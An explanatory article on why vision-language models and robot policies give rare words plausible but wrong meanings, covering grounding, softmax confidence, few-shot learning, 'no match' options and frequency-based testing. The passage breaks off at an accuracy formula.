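# Plausible but wrong word meanings in models that connect language to images

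## What a plausible but wrong word meaning is

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images together with text so that it can connect words with what pictures show. People use such models to sort photographs, answer questions about images, find named objects and, more recently, steer robots. The connection is mostly right for common words. However, a model sometimes assigns a rare or unfamiliar word a wrong meaning that is close to the right one, and then applies that wrong meaning quite consistently.

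Suppose a table holds a yellow block and a caramel-coloured block. A robot is told to "pick up the caramel block" and picks up the yellow one, then does so again when the blocks swap places. The robot behaves as if "caramel" meant yellow, since random guessing would not be so consistent.

The caramel case is an illustration, not a reported experiment. The nearest published result is in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026), which compared the colour associations of 316 people and 162 models on 100 words. Each answer was one of 480 colours on a board. For "egg", people most often chose an orange and the models a yellow; for "ruby", people chose a red and the models a pink. The parallel is loose because these words name things rather than colours, but here too the models chose a neighbouring colour instead of the right one.

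### Referent, extension and the hidden error

Grounding is the link between a word and the things it picks out in images or in the world. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) write in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* that an agent that follows instructions has to ground them by associating words with the corresponding objects around it. A word's referent is the particular object it picks out in a scene. Its extension is everything it correctly applies to, in any scene. Lake and Murphy (2020) review the referential view of meaning in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. On this view, someone who fully understands "dog" would apply it to all dogs and only to dogs.

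Lake and Murphy adopt psychologists' usual assumption that speakers recognise dogs, including dogs not yet born, by using a concept or mental description. Speakers couldn't do this from a memorised list of every dog. Similarly, training gives a model an internal rule for applying a word such as "caramel", and everything the rule covers is the word's extension for that model. A plausible but wrong meaning is a stable rule that is close to the right one, or fits the training examples, but picks out the wrong set of things. The rule may be shifted to a neighbouring colour, or it may be too narrow or too wide. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found rules that were too wide. It gave five VLMs made-up names for pictured objects, and the models went on accepting a name for altered versions of the object that people rejected.

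A model can have the wrong extension for a word and still pick the right referent, so the error can stay hidden. For example, a model for which "caramel" means yellow might have to find the caramel-coloured block in a scene that also has a blue block and a green block. It picks the correct block, because that block is the closest to yellow. If a yellow block is added to the scene, the model picks the yellow block instead.

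Let f(o) measure how well an object o fits the right meaning of a word, and g(o) how well it fits the model's meaning. The model picks the right object in a scene whenever the same object has the highest f and the highest g. This can hold in a thousand scenes even if f and g differ over a large range of shades. If the training scenes and the test scenes both lack a yellow rival, the model will score 100% on "caramel" and still have the wrong meaning for the word. The error appears under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which in this case is the addition of one yellow block.

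### The same problem in people

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the underlying difficulty in 1960. In his example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts, a translator hears a speaker of a completely unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator writes down "rabbit", then checks by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits are in view and when an owl is. The answers fit "rabbit", but they fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear.

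Quine concluded from this that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The caramel problem depends only on the weaker point that the same examples can support more than one meaning. It is also easier to resolve, because a tester who suspects the confusion can put a yellow block next to a caramel-coloured one, whereas a rabbit never appears without its parts.

Children learning a colour word make the same kind of mistake. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) had nursery-school teachers use "chromium" in passing to mean olive green with 19 three-year-olds. For example, while setting up for snacks, a teacher would point to two trays and ask for "the chromium one", not the red one. A child could fetch the right tray by avoiding the red one, without attending to the new word, so success at the task did not show what the child took "chromium" to mean.

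About a week later, an experimenter showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children chose olive, and ten did after two more encounters with the word. These counts overstate what the children had learned, since 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word also chose olive. Olive was an odd colour, and children often assume that a new word names something they have no name for yet (psychologists call this mutual exclusivity). Even after the extra encounters, the evidence for a difference from the control group was weak (p < .08).

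Two of the children came to treat "chromium" as another word for green. One chose ordinary green as the chromium colour and, when the experimenter asked whether chromium was a colour, replied "I know, green." The other chose olive for both "chromium" and "green". This second child would have passed any test that asked only for the chromium one, but Carey and Bartlett found the mistake because they also asked about "green".

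### What different models do with a word

A language-conditioned model is any model whose output for a scene depends on the words it receives. Four kinds are relevant here, and a wrong word meaning shows up differently in each.

A contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, turns the text into one vector and the image into another. It then scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

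score(w, i) = (T_w · I_i) / (‖T_w‖ ‖I_i‖)

where T_w is the vector for the word and I_i the vector for the image. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues ran the word through each model's text encoder and all 480 colour patches through its image encoder, then ranked the patches by this score. Some patch always comes first, even for a word that means nothing, and that fact causes trouble further on.

An image-question model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Sumers and colleagues asked one such model, the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo, "What is this object?" about pictures from a simulated house. A wrong meaning can appear when such a model describes a yellow block as caramel, or answers yes when asked whether the block is caramel.

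An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a phrase the user chooses, and returns boxes around the regions that match the phrase. Earlier detectors worked from a fixed list of categories. If the phrase is "caramel block" and the highest-scoring box surrounds the yellow block, the user can see the error.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its interpretation of a word is visible only in where the arm goes, and the arm can fail for reasons unrelated to words. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) sorts the failures from 70 real-robot trials per method into four classes: the wrong object for the instruction, a detector error, a bad grasp, and an attempt on an object blocked by another. Wrong-object failures were the most common for every method.

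Many systems chain several of these models together. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a failure in which the instruction referred to the bowl next to the cookie box. The detector, Grounding DINO, found the candidate bowls, but a VLM then chose the bowl next to the ramekin, so the controller grasped the wrong one. In another run, the VLM chose correctly but the gripper repeatedly failed to take hold. A success rate alone does not distinguish these two failures, though only the first involves the meaning of the instruction.

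### Four errors that look like a wrong meaning

A robot that takes the yellow block does not necessarily have the wrong meaning for "caramel". Other faults lead to the same choice, and they need different repairs.

A model that picks the yellow block on hearing "caramel" may be unable to tell the two colours apart, perhaps because of the lighting, or because the image encoder discards the difference. To find out, a tester can show it a caramel-coloured sample without naming the colour and have it find the matching block. Carey and Bartlett did this with the children in their study, who had to post strips of coloured paper into boxes of the same colour, and at the outset 78% made mistakes. If a model can match the colours but still picks the yellow block on hearing "caramel", it has the wrong meaning for the word. Models that process images in the same way can still differ in the colour words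 they use. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions of an image-question model, InternVL, that extract the same visual features but have language models of different sizes. The share of answers drawn from 21 common colour terms was 73% with 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. These figures measure choice of vocabulary, not correctness, but image processing cannot explain the variation.

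The model may instead be ignoring the instruction. Changing the word while keeping the scene fixed tests for this. A policy that goes to the same block for "caramel", "yellow" and "blue" is not using the word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports such a case in the policy Being-H0.5. When the red object was on top, the policy succeeded every time on "top" and 95% of the time on "red". It did badly on "bottom" and "blue", often grasping the upper object whatever the instruction. The same paper describes another failure, in which "red" set off a downward movement because red had gone with moving down in training. Changing the word would not expose this failure, because the word does affect the behaviour, but moving the red object to the top does.

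Some policies do respond to language. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces the effect of altered instructions, from synonyms to an empty string, through the movement-generating parts of two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and finds that particular layers in each are sensitive to the instruction. But a policy can also understand an instruction and still act wrongly. In the mathematics tasks of *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), a robot has to pick the block with the right answer. One policy that writes out its reasoning first often grasped a block successfully but failed the task. In 89.93% of those failures, the written reasoning had reached the correct answer but the arm took the wrong block, so the arm's choice alone would have wrongly suggested a reasoning error.

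A third possibility is that the model handles familiar words properly but gives the same default colour for any word it cannot interpret. Nonsense words can be used to test for this. If a model answers yellow to both "caramel" and "glimborp", the yellow has nothing to do with caramel. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave their 162 models 16 inputs without any colour meaning: numbers, words such as "the" and "of", pronounceable non-words and random strings. In their table of results, 44 models (27%) defaulted to a definite colour, 45 defaulted to the greyest cell of the board, and 73 showed no systematic preference. (The running text instead describes four groups and gives 42% with some colour bias, so the exact share is uncertain.) One model, MobileCLIP-S2, answered yellow to at least three of the four inputs in two of the four kinds of nonsense. For that model, a yellow answer to "caramel"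 would be very weak evidence of a wrong meaning.

Defaults can also make a model look better than it is. A model that answers blue to everything unfamiliar will get "winter" right.

Finally, the word may be ambiguous in that scene, and then people will disagree too. Giving people the same scene and word shows how much they disagree. In the colour-description game of *Colors in Context* (2017), human listeners found the intended colour 97% of the time when the alternatives were far from it, and 83% when they were close. If the two blocks on the table were a pale caramel and a dark honey yellow, a model that erred one time in six might be doing as well as a person. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues account for such disagreement in their scoring by testing each person's choice against everyone else's. By that measure, 11% of human answers fell outside the consensus for foods and 20% for pop-culture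 names, and a model should be expected to match those rates rather than zero. However, the boundary of the consensus widens as people's answers spread out, so a low rate of outliers does not prove that people chose nearly the same colour. For a word like "caramel", the scatter of the answers is worth checking too.

### Rare and unseen at which stage

Modern models learn in stages, often first from enormous collections of web text and images and then from a much smaller specialised set. Calling a word "rare" or "unseen" therefore means little without naming the stage. A word may never appear in the instructions used to train a robot, yet be very common in the text and captions from an earlier stage.

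GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, shows the difference between a word that is absent from the robot data and a word whose meaning the policy has not learned. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) tested it on two tasks that differ only in the landmark word telling the robot which of two bowls to take. When that word was replaced with synonyms absent from the training instructions, the policy still went to the bowl that the synonym named. Made-up words did not have this effect. With synonyms, however, the robot completed 67.6% of the episodes of one task, against 100% with the original word. An unfamiliar word can therefore keep the robot from finishing a task even when it chooses the right object.

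Sumers and colleagues deliberately created the gap between stages by removing every episode that mentioned any of ten object names, including "plane", "racket" and "pear", before training a simulated robot. When told to lift one of these objects, the robot succeeded 7.1% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Flamingo had learned about such objects from the internet, so the researchers used it to label what the robot was holding at the end of each of about 10,000 attempts, then retrained the robot on those labels. Its success rate rose to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% when it was trained on perfect labels.

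They then gave Flamingo worked examples to improve its labels. The share of labels containing the correct name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the retrained agent's score fell to 52.9%. Without the examples, Flamingo's bad labels had mostly been irrelevant, such as "ping pong paddle" for a racket, and did the agent little harm. With the examples, a bad label was nearly always the name of another object in the set, and the agent learned to attach that name to the wrong object.

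## How a model gives a meaning to a word it hardly knows

The robot with the caramel block is fictional, but a real model has made the same kind of mistake. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduces MAC, a model that answers questions about images, and examines its errors on questions written by people. MAC sometimes took "caramel" to mean yellow when the questioner meant brown, and sometimes treated a cylinder as a "circle" when the questioner meant only the spheres. Neither word was in the model's main training set.

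A model can get a plausible but wrong meaning from text, from having too few examples, or from having to choose among the concepts it already has. One error may have all three causes. Distinguishing them is still useful, because more pictures of caramel-coloured objects would not fix a model that cannot represent a new colour.

### A place inherited from text

A text encoder first cuts its input into pieces from a fixed list, which contains common words whole but only fragments of rarer ones. It might split "chartreuse" into "chart" and "reuse", neither of which has anything to do with colour. Each piece has a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The encoder's layers then mix the vectors of neighbouring pieces, so the result for a word depends on the sentence around it.

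Training on text adjusts each word's vector to help predict which words occur together, so words from similar sentences end up with similar vectors. A rare word therefore gets a rough meaning before the model has connected it to any picture. If "caramel" mostly occurs near "golden", "honey" and "sauce", its vector will lie among those of warm colours and sweet foods. But those sentences may not show whether caramel is closer to yellow or brown.

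To choose among objects, a contrastive model takes the cosine similarity between the word's vector and each object's vector, as in the score given earlier, and converts the similarities into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(i | w) = exp(s · cos(T_w, I_i)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(T_w, I_j))

The sum runs over all the objects on offer, and s is a scale factor. (Many papers give its inverse, the temperature.)

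Suppose "caramel" has a similarity of 0.27 with a yellow block, 0.25 with a brown block (the right one) and 0.20 with a blue block. Multiplying these by a scale of 100 gives exponents of 27, 25 and 20. Subtracting 27 from each exponent leaves the proportions unchanged and gives exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and exp(−7) ≈ 0.001. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.136, gives probabilities of about 0.88 for yellow, 0.12 for brown and 0.001 for blue.

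The model gives the yellow block, which is wrong, a probability of 88% because its similarity to the word is 0.02 higher than that of the brown block, which is right. The word's vector is 74.3 degrees from the yellow block and 75.5 degrees from the brown one. If a slightly different vector had swapped those two values, the brown block would have had the 88%. The odds between two objects are exp(s × the difference in similarity), where s is the scale. Here the odds are e², or about 7.4 to one, so a large scale turns a small error in the vector into a confident choice. With a scale of 10, the same similarities would give probabilities of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.21, with yellow still first but by much less. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the word.

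Without the yellow block, the same faulty vector gives the brown one a probability of 0.993, so the error stays hidden.

### How precisely text can place a colour

Language models trained on text alone give an idea of how much of a colour word's place among other colour words can come from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether colour words that lie close together in three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, also lie close together in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They took the names that 51 speakers of American English had given to 330 colour chips and placed each name at the average position of its chips in CIELAB.

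The researchers ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by similarity in each space and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean the same order. When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached about 0.25. fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so text does contain information about how colours relate, but the match is loose.

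Where a language model's placement of a colour word matched CIELAB well, the agreement came from broad groups. For example, BERT placed "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and far from "olive" and "black", as CIELAB does. Within a group, however, the order of the words did not match consistently. A model that captures the groups but not the order within them could easily place "caramel" next to the wrong colour word.

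Abdou and colleagues also looked for features of text that correlate with a better match. Colour words that occur mostly in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched worse, and words that describe many different things matched better. How often a word occurred in sentences like "the banana is yellow" made no measurable difference. This suggests that "caramel" should match badly, since most texts probably use it for a food rather than to describe the colours of various objects. But caramel is a warm colour, and warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. The study does not settle the question, because it left out the least common colour terms, such as "seafoam" and "puke".

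A rough layout may become more useful once a model knows where a few of the words belong, just as someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north also knows where south is. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with colours on GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the names of 63 colours with their RGB codes, the amounts of red, green and blue that define a colour on a screen. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 were all close to a single one of those six, such as red. GPT-3 was then given the codes of colours outside that group, such as navy blue, and had to name them.

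GPT-3's first answer was right 23% of the time, against 6% to 11% for four smaller models. (The paper's text gives over 40%, but its table of results has 23%.) GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from the web, so the researchers also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations between the colours the same. GPT-3 still got 21% right, compared with 11% when the names were placed at random, so it was evidently using the relations between the words.

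Many of the wrong answers were near misses, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, the colour GPT-3 named was 96 units from the right one, compared with 175 for a random colour name. If caramel in the example has the code (200, 140, 30), brown (150, 75, 0) and yellow (255, 255, 0), then brown is 87 units from caramel and yellow is 131. A typical miss would be enough to turn caramel into brown, and a somewhat larger one would turn it into yellow.

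The scoring was also lenient toward broad names, because any part of the right name counted. For "deep tuscan red", "red" was a correct answer but "wine" was not. A model that called every shade of red "red" would have passed many of these items, even though its meanings for the finer terms were too broad.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Larger models did better in both studies, so current models probably place colours more precisely. Neither study measured how well a model distinguishes a rare shade from the shades closest to it.

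### Too few examples

Pictures can correct what text leaves open, but a rare word comes with few of them. In 2007 the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a way to calculate what a rational learner should conclude from a few examples of a new word. The learner starts with several possible meanings, or hypotheses, and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any example. After n examples, the probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to

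P(h) × (1 / |h|)ⁿ

if h covers all the examples, and zero if it does not. Here |h| is the number of things that h covers. The reason for dividing by it is that a meaning with 20 shades would produce any particular shade only one time in 20, while a meaning with four shades would produce it one time in four. Each example therefore counts more in favour of a narrow meaning than of a wide one.

A learner might consider three meanings for the word "caramel": a narrow band of 4 colour chips, which is correct; yellow, which covers 10 chips; and a broad tan, which covers 20. Yellow is a familiar concept, so its prior probability is 0.75, against 0.05 for the narrow band and 0.20 for tan. All the examples happen to fall where the three meanings overlap.

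After one example, the narrow band has a weight of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, yellow has 0.75/10 = 0.075, and tan has 0.20/20 = 0.01. The sum is 0.0975, so the probability of yellow is 0.075/0.0975, or about 0.77. Each further example multiplies the odds of the narrow band against yellow by 10/4 = 2.5.

| Meaning of "caramel" | Chips | Prior | After 1 example | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
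| Narrow band | 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Yellow | 10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Broad tan | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The hypotheses and numbers are invented to illustrate a general point. The first example makes the learner slightly surer of the wrong meaning, because it counts against tan more than it counts against yellow. No later example contradicts yellow either. The evidence against yellow is that all five examples fall in the same four shades. If "caramel" meant yellow, the chance of this happening with five random examples would be 0.4⁵, about 1%.

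That reasoning holds only if the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If someone instead photographs whatever is on the table and labels it afterwards, the narrow range of shades reflects what was on the table, the factor 1/|h| drops out, and yellow stays at 0.75 however many examples are added. Similarly, a hundred recordings of the same caramel block in a robot dataset provide little more evidence about the range of the word than one recording would.

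Loose usage can also undo what the learner has worked out. Suppose a sixth example is a yellowish chip that someone calls caramel, and it lies outside the narrow band but inside both yellow and tan. The formula rules out the narrow band completely, and the probability of yellow jumps from 0.13 to over 0.99. A learner that allowed for labelling mistakes would shift less. Hudson and Manning suspected that their model made errors for a similar reason, because people had used words like "caramel" in different senses across the dataset, but they did not test this.

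A neural network does not perform this calculation. Its starting vectors and the image features it already has act as something like a prior, and each example then moves the vectors by a small step. Unlike the calculation, training can stop once a wrong meaning works well enough. Vong and Lake (2022), in *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks*, trained small networks to match words to pictured objects. The training rule adjusted the vectors until words and objects that had appeared together scored higher than mismatched pairs by a margin of 1. Beyond that margin, the error is zero and the vectors no longer move.

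Suppose a network trained with a margin loss treats "caramel" as meaning yellow. If that meaning already separates caramel blocks from the blue and green ones by the full margin, another caramel block doesn't change the network. A Bayesian learner would keep narrowing its hypothesis. With a softmax-based training rule, the error never quite reaches zero, but the corrections become very small.

More data does not help either if all of it fits both the right and the wrong meaning of a word. The evidence comes from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and machine-written questions about them. In the CLEVR-CoGenT variant, all the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and all the cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the second test condition, the two shapes swap colours. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring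 and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, found that their model answered 96.6% of questions correctly with the original pairing and 73.7% with the swapped one. They did not find this surprising, because training without any red cubes does not reward a model for learning that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape.

*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar drop with a different design, from 98.3% to 75.6%. The colour and shape words were among the most common in the dataset, and spheres appeared in every colour throughout. The models had plenty of examples of "red", but too few in which colour varied independently of shape.

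### Choosing among the concepts a model already has

A model that has learned a fixed set of concepts may have to express any new word in terms of them. The clearest record of this comes from CLEVR-Humans, the dataset on which MAC misread "caramel". Johnson and colleagues created it by asking online workers to write questions about CLEVR's pictures that would be hard for a clever robot to answer. The workers could use any words, but the answers had to come from CLEVR's short list. The researchers removed questions that most other workers got wrong, leaving 17,817 for training and 7,145 for testing.

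Their model had two parts. One translated the question into a program, a sequence of operations such as finding the cubes, keeping the red ones and counting them. The other ran the program on the image, with a small network for each operation. To adapt the model to human questions, they gave each new word a random vector and then trained the translating part using the answers alone. The visual operations stayed fixed, so a new word could acquire a meaning only by triggering existing operations.

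This was enough for some words, such as "box", which the model learned to send to the operation for cubes. It often failed when no operation was close in meaning, as with "What color is the object with a unique shape?", because none of its operations identified unique shapes. Overall, training on the human questions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 66.6%.

Perez and colleagues replaced the list of operations with a more flexible method, FiLM. The question determines two numbers for each of the image network's internal feature maps, one that multiplies the map and one that shifts it. A new word can therefore strengthen, weaken or switch off visual features in combinations that no earlier word had used. The researchers too adapted only the language side to the human questions, and accuracy rose from 56.6% to 75.9%. The model correctly found the object that was "the color of grass". But when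 asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were gone, it answered "rubber", which is not a shape.

MAC did better still, going from 57.4% to 81.5%, and it correctly answered yes to "Are any objects gold?" Gold is not one of CLEVR's eight colours, so the model must have connected the word to a visual feature it had already learned, perhaps yellow. One correct answer is not enough to identify that feature, and the same connection may produce a wrong answer for a picture containing a brown metal object.

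*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) also reports that its model learned "gold". The model's new words started from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, instead of random vectors, so it had the benefit of the first route as well. It reached 76.2%, below MAC. The two designs differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the starting vectors, but Hudson and Manning had tried GloVe in an earlier version of MAC and found only a marginal improvement on the human questions. With about 18,000 training questions and a handful of concepts to choose from, knowledge from text apparently added little.

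Bogin and colleagues also checked 150 validation questions by hand, though the samples for each type of question were very small. The model got 10 of 12 questions with "all" right and 8 of 10 with superlatives such as "smallest", but only 3 of 8 with other spatial relations such as "near" and neither of the two about reflections and shadows. Misspelled words are a natural test of unseen words, since the right meaning is obvious to a person. Of five questions with misspelled words, the model got only the one about "green cumes" right, and failed on others such as "rubber spehres".

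CLEVR's limited choice of colours explains why MAC could not learn "caramel" as a separate shade between brown and yellow, but not why it picked yellow when brown, the correct option, was available. The error is unlikely to have come from text, because the published model's word vectors started out random. The remaining explanation, which Hudson and Manning also favoured, is that the model learned the word from a few examples that used it inconsistently. The evidence is thin, since they did not count these errors or report how often "caramel" occurred in training. About half of the model's errors on human questions came from kinds of reasoning it had never encountered, and a fifth from faulty or ambiguous questions.

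### Letting a word match nothing

All of these models have to give an answer, even for a word they haven't learned. Given a word and a set of objects, the networks that Vong and Lake trained pick the object with the highest score. The researchers examined seven phenomena in human word learning, and the networks failed on those that depend on mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a new word refers to something without a known name. Shown a yellow block, a blue block and a third block of another color, a person who knew "yellow" and "blue" might guess that "caramel" meant the third.

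A model could instead report that a word is unknown. The system in *VQA with No Questions-Answers Training* (Vatashsky and Ullman, 2018) translates a question into a graph of objects, properties and relations, then looks for a trained detector for each. If a detector is missing, the system reports which one, for example "Unknown relation 'in between'".

On CLEVR-Humans, the version with the largest vocabulary scored 48.7%, while a version limited to CLEVR's own concepts scored 60.6%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because an answer of "unknown" always counts as wrong, while a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Vatashsky and Ullman suggested giving partial credit to answers that correctly identify what is missing. Without it, a model can score higher by treating an unfamiliar word as a familiar one.

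*GAVAGAI* (Pal, Banerjee and Pani, 2026) includes "no match" as an option while the model is learning words. The training data are video from a camera on one infant's head and the speech around the child. The paper estimates that 74.2% of the content words named nothing in view. "Hungry" in "Are you hungry?" is a typical case. An ordinary softmax over image regions must still assign "hungry" to one of them, and such words end up linked to things that are always in view, such as hands and the floor.

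Their method sets up a table for each scene, with a row for every word, a column for every image region and an extra column for "nothing". Each cell has a cost C_ij, which is low when the vectors of word i and region j are similar. The cost of "nothing" comes from a small network that takes the word's vector as input. The method then looks for the assignment P that minimises

Σ_ij P_ij C_ij − ε H(P)

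under two conditions: the shares of each word must add up to 1, and the total that region j receives from all the words must not exceed a cap b_j. H(P) is the entropy of the assignment, which is higher when a word's share is spread over several columns, and ε sets how much this counts. The "nothing" column has no cap. Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal transport, because it amounts to moving fixed quantities to a set of destinations at the lowest cost.

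The algorithm finds the assignment by rescaling each row to add up to 1, scaling down any column that exceeds its cap, and repeating both steps eight times. If no column reaches its cap, the result is a softmax with one additional option. During training, the model learns to predict captions as usual, and a second term in its objective draws together the vectors of words and regions that the assignment has matched.

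Pal and colleagues compared four versions, first in a simulation with 60 objects in which 80% of the words named nothing, and then on the infant video. Picking at random would be correct 1.7% of the time in the simulation and 25% of the time on the video, where the model chose among four pictures.

| Training | Simulation | Infant video |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 5.8% | 32.4% |
| With softmax matching | 0.0% | 28.1% |
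| With a "nothing" option | 1.7% | 41.5% |
| With "nothing" and caps | 7.5% | 48.7% |

In both settings, forcing every word to match a region was worse than no matching. The "nothing" option helped a lot on the real video, but in the simulation it only brought accuracy up to chance. The model also needed the caps to beat plain captioning there, and even with both it was right only 7.5% of the time. When only 20% of the simulated words named nothing, the full method reached 70.0%, not far above the 65.0% for simple softmax matching. The "nothing" option helps most when words and pictures are poorly matched, which is more common in talk to a baby than in image captions.

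Pal and colleagues describe the caps as a form of mutual exclusivity, but the caps seem to help by preventing words from being attached to hands and floors, not by enforcing a general rule that each object has one name. In the published settings, the cap for an average region is 1.2 times the number of words in an average scene, so it would rarely restrict anything. Only regions that appear very often get a cap low enough to be restrictive. When the researchers gave all regions the same cap, accuracy on the video was 43.1%, hardly better than the 41.5% without caps.

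A model could also fail by assigning every word to "nothing", so the training objective includes a penalty when the average share of "nothing" in a scene rises above 60%. About 74% of the words in the video name nothing visible, so the penalty wrongly pushes some of them toward visible things, although its weight is small.

A "nothing" option helps when no object matches a word well, but it gives little protection with "caramel" because the wrong block is a good match. In the earlier calculation, the similarities were 0.27 for yellow, 0.25 for brown and 0.20 for blue. If "nothing" is added with a value of 0.22 and the table holds only a blue block, the model answers "nothing" with a probability of 0.88, whereas without the option it would have been certain of blue. But if the yellow and brown blocks are there, yellow still gets 0.87 and "nothing" less than 0.01. Raising the value to 0.28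 would make the model reject the yellow block about 70% of the time, but it would also reject correct matches for other words with a similarity of 0.27.

The method also has a weakness with colour words because it assigns each word to a region separately. The words of "big blue truck" can end up on different regions even though they all describe the same one. Pal and colleagues propose assigning whole phrases instead, which would keep "caramel" together with "block".

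## Finding the words at risk from how often they occur

People may use thousands of different words with a robot or an image search tool, and building test scenes for all of them would take too long. Counting how often each word occurs in the training data is an easy way to decide which to test first. When a word has few examples, the model has little evidence to correct a poor first guess at its meaning, so testers should start with the words people use that are rarest in the training data.

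### Counting the uses that can teach a word

The list of words should come from the users, either from logs of past requests or from people describing typical scenes in their own words. The tester then counts each word in the data for every training stage, adding up its inflected forms. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) also combined inflected forms in *LongTail-Swap* when they chose rare words for testing text-only language models, because a word that occurs only twice may have a very common plural.

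Each synonym needs its own count. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT list the common names for each thing, then searched captions for any of them. The combined count shows whether a thing appears often in a model's training data, but not whether the model has learned a particular name for it. In LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, "ATM" is ten times as frequent as "cash machine". A model may therefore recognise the machine well but have learned one of its names badly, which is why swapping in the more common name can work as a correction.

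A use counts only if the picture shows what the word refers to. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched the captions for each word, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and kept the pairs in which both steps found the same thing. In 5% of the pairs in one large collection and 36% in another, the caption and picture had none of the searched words in common. To use this method for colour words, a tester would have to add adjectives to the caption index, which was built around nouns. The method would also count the wrong pictures if the tagging model itself applied "caramel" to yellow things.

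Reading a sample by hand avoids the second weakness. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched captions for keywords and read 100 of the matches for each type of keyword. They then multiplied the total number of matches by the share of the sample that were real, visible uses. The table applies the same method to five colour words, using invented numbers.

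| Word | Uses in text corpus | Captions with the word | Colour visible, of 100 checked | Estimated visible uses | Different robot instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chartreuse | 20,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 0 |
| caramel | 600,000 | 80,000 | 3 | 2,400 | 0 |
| salmon | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 0 |
| teal | 200,000 | 60,000 | 70 | 42,000 | 3 |
| yellow | 5,000,000 | 900,000 | 80 | 720,000 | 140 |

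The words are in order of risk, with the fewest visible uses first. "Caramel" ranks as riskier than "teal" even though it appears in more captions, because most of those captions are about food. It has only twice as many useful examples as "chartreuse". The order of the top three is uncertain, because 3 out of 100 is a rough estimate. The true share could easily be from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 500 to 6,800 captions, so the tester should read more captions before relying on the ranking.

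"Caramel" is common in text, so a model will have learned how it relates to other words, but few pictures are available to correct what the model learned. A plausible but wrong meaning seems more likely for such a word than for one that is rare in both text and pictures, though no study has compared the two directly.

Robot data are so repetitive that it is better to count the different instructions and objects a word occurs with than its total occurrences. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, found that the more than 3.7 million instructions in the RT-1 dataset include only 577 different ones, made from 49 different words. Each instruction therefore occurs about 6,400 times on average. BRIDGE, a more varied dataset, has 1,189 different words. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life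 Human Activity Videos* (2025) measures vocabulary by the number of words that occur at least 100 times, but one instruction repeated 100 times is enough for all its words to count.

Most of what users say will have a count of zero at the robot stage. A zero alone is not alarming, since GR00T N1.7 chose the right bowl when given synonyms missing from its robot instructions. It is more worrying if the word also has few visible uses in the captions.

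### Evidence that frequency predicts accuracy

The main evidence dates from 2024. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets and counted them in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They compared the counts with the results of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images. For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

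accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

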